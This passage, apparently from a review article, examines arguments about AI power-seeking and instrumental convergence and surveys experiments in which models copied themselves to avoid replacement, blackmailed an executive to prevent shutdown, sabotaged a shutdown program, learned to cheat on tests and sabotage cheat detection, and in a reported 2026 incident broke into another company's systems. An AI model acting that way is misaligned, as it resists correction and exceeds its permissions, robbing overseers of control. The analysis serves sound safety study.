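A more basic objection is that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, yet few try to become one, because it takes time and they might fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

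Thorstad adds that people have more than one goal. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Someone arguing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe must therefore show that it will seek so much power that people permanently lose control, and that nothing else it values will outweigh its reasons for doing so. It isn't enough to show that power is useful to AI, or even that AI will seek some power.

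Gallow explored how much can be predicted about an agent without knowing its goals by imagining a perfectly rational AI with randomly chosen desires. Such an AI would be somewhat more likely than chance to choose options that leave less to luck, keep its desires as they are, or give it more choices later, but Gallow found no general tendency to seek survival or resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the preference for keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

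In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis. Power helps with most goals, but often one can't say which of two options gives more of it. If one option would let an AI run a bank and another would let it run a laboratory, each makes possible things the other doesn't, so the AI's choice depends on what it wants. The thesis is more predictive when an option offers nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite. The thesis is therefore a poor guide to everyday behaviour but a more serious worry about an AI that has a real chance of taking control of everything.

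In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler objects that the thesis applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that many discussions leave out this condition. A system can write an excellent plan for running a factory without trying to carry it out. Drexler proposes dividing large projects so that some AI systems suggest plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out limited tasks with limited authority. These systems could all be extremely capable without needing lasting goals of their own.

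The proposal shows that great ability doesn't require a power-seeking agent, but companies may not organise their systems as it describes. Many now sell AI agents that act on their own for hours or days. Such an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a lifelong goal, because being switched off on the second day of a three-day job would prevent it from finishing. But that reason disappears once the job is done, and most jobs don't require controlling a country. Instrumental convergence therefore makes it more plausible that an agent would avoid an interruption than that it would try to rule the world.

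Heylighen argues that no AI could pursue these instrumental goals thoroughly enough to be dangerous. A chess game with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns could unfold in about 4 × 10^88 ways, more than any computer could examine, and the real world is far more complicated. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and would never finish. But chess programs beat every human player without examining all possible games. An AI wouldn't have to deal with every obstacle either, and its off switch would be unusually easy to identify as one.

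Heylighen's better argument, which resembles Thorstad's, is that living things have many values that limit one another, and that language models have learned a similar mixture from people. On this view, a language model asked to maximise paperclip production wouldn't suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify the right answer, which is some reassurance that it wouldn't misunderstand instructions in this way. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do when acting rightly would make it harder to finish a task.

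### Motives learned from human writing

Language models learn from text by and about people, who want to stay alive and often want money and influence. A model that predicts such text well has to predict what ambitious or frightened people would do. *The Resource Frame* calls this the "mimicry channel". Natural selection produced some of these motives in people, and a model could act them out without having gone through natural selection itself.

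Drexler thinks the urge to stay alive affects nearly everything an animal does, whereas a model's imitation of that urge depends on the context and further training can change it. The same model can write as a dictator in one conversation and a monk in the next. Boudry reports a similar view from Séb Krier of Google, who criticises the assumption that AI abilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". Boudry agrees, and thinks a model's lies aren't evidence of self-interest, just as its declarations of love aren't evidence of romantic feelings.

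The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Krier had criticised, replied that people at AI companies routinely talk about their models' motivations because this helps predict what the models will do. Both sides could be right, because a pattern that depends on context can still be predictable if the same context keeps occurring. If a model tends to behave like a threatened employee whenever it reads that someone plans to replace it, the company that runs it needs to know this, even if the model behaves perfectly otherwise.

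Heylighen thinks models have mostly good examples to imitate, because authors usually write what their readers find morally acceptable, and public documents rarely contain plans for murder or theft. He overlooks novels, war histories and crime reports. Training text also includes stories about AI, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL turns on its crew to save itself. A model playing an AI that faces shutdown has many such scenes to draw on.

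The behaviour could cause harm even if it is only imitation. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical of claims that AI wants to survive, told Quanta Magazine that AI systems with access to your bank account could still have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Whether the behaviour is imitation matters more for finding a remedy. Developers might reduce imitation by changing the training text or the role they give a model, but this would do little about an agent whose reasoning leads it to avoid shutdown so that it can finish its job.

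### Training that rewards scores

Reinforcement learning can also teach a system to avoid human control, because behaviour its designers didn't want sometimes earns a high score. Thorstad describes an agent that earned rewards when it could see few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head.

Interruptions can have a similar effect. Suppose a supervisor interrupts an agent in 10% of its training tasks, and the agent gets 1 point for each task it finishes. An agent that accepts interruptions averages 0.9 points per task, while one that blocks them averages 1. Training will therefore encourage blocking, even though nobody rewarded survival and the agent has no rivals.

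Designers can change this by deducting 2 points whenever the agent blocks an interruption. Blocking then averages 0.8 points, less than accepting. But if the grader detects only one blocked interruption in four, blocking averages 0.95 points, and training encourages it again. The outcome depends on what the grader rewards and can detect, much as the outcome of breeding depends on which traits the breeder selects.

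Drexler points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Similarly, the agent in this example learns to prevent interruptions during a task, but nothing in its rewards gives it a reason to keep running between tasks. It might still learn something broader, such as a habit of getting around any restriction that keeps it from a good score. That habit would be more dangerous in an agent with access to real computer systems, where passwords and extra computing power can help with many tasks.

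### What tests of AI models found

The best-known tests put a model in a situation where it could resist being shut down or replaced. Critics object that the testers often in effect told the model what to do. In a 2025 lecture, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it, and concluded that it really didn't want them to shut it down. Quanta Magazine traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI. The testers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email about its replacement, which would have a different aim, and information about how it could copy itself.

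The objection is strong in this case. The test doesn't show that the chatbot wanted to survive for its own sake, but it does show the chatbot treating its survival as a means to a goal people had given it, as instrumental convergence predicts. Few users would tell an AI that nothing else matters, but an agent might receive a badly worded instruction that means much the same.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies. In one test, the model managed a fictional company's email and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so these rates don't show how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use.

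In these runs the model also had a goal that the company was about to abandon, which gave it a reason to stay. But Anthropic had earlier run a similar test where the replacement was more capable than Claude Opus 4 and shared its values. The model still resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, although letting the replacement take over should have served its goals at least as well. That is hard to explain by instrumental convergence. Imitation is a better explanation, since blackmail is a familiar next step in stories about a threatened employee who discovers a secret. The model's own comments suggest that it wasn't just playing along with the testers, although it may have been. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

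In a simpler experiment by Palisade Research, also from 2025, models worked through a series of easy mathematics problems, with no secret to exploit and no grand goal. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would cause a program to shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged that program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

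It is much harder to argue here that the testers suggested resistance, but the instructions did conflict, because the model couldn't finish all the problems if it allowed the shutdown. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and told o3 that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, it stopped interfering. This suggests that o3 was mainly trying to complete its task, as one would expect after training that rewards finished work. Palisade later found that some other models, including Grok 4, still interfered when the instructions clearly forbade it. The results also varied with the prompt's wording, including how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake, so imitation may have played a part too.

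In another Anthropic experiment, from November 2025, researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations. When researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Rewards taught the model to cheat, but the misbehaviour probably spread because of what the model had learned from human writing about the kind of character who cheats.

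All of these experiments used artificial situations and models that newer ones have since replaced. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face affected real computer systems, and no tester had asked for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. That aim fits best with training that rewards scores. Access to another company's computers was useful for learning this, as instrumental convergence would predict, and taking it didn't require a wish to dominate anyone.
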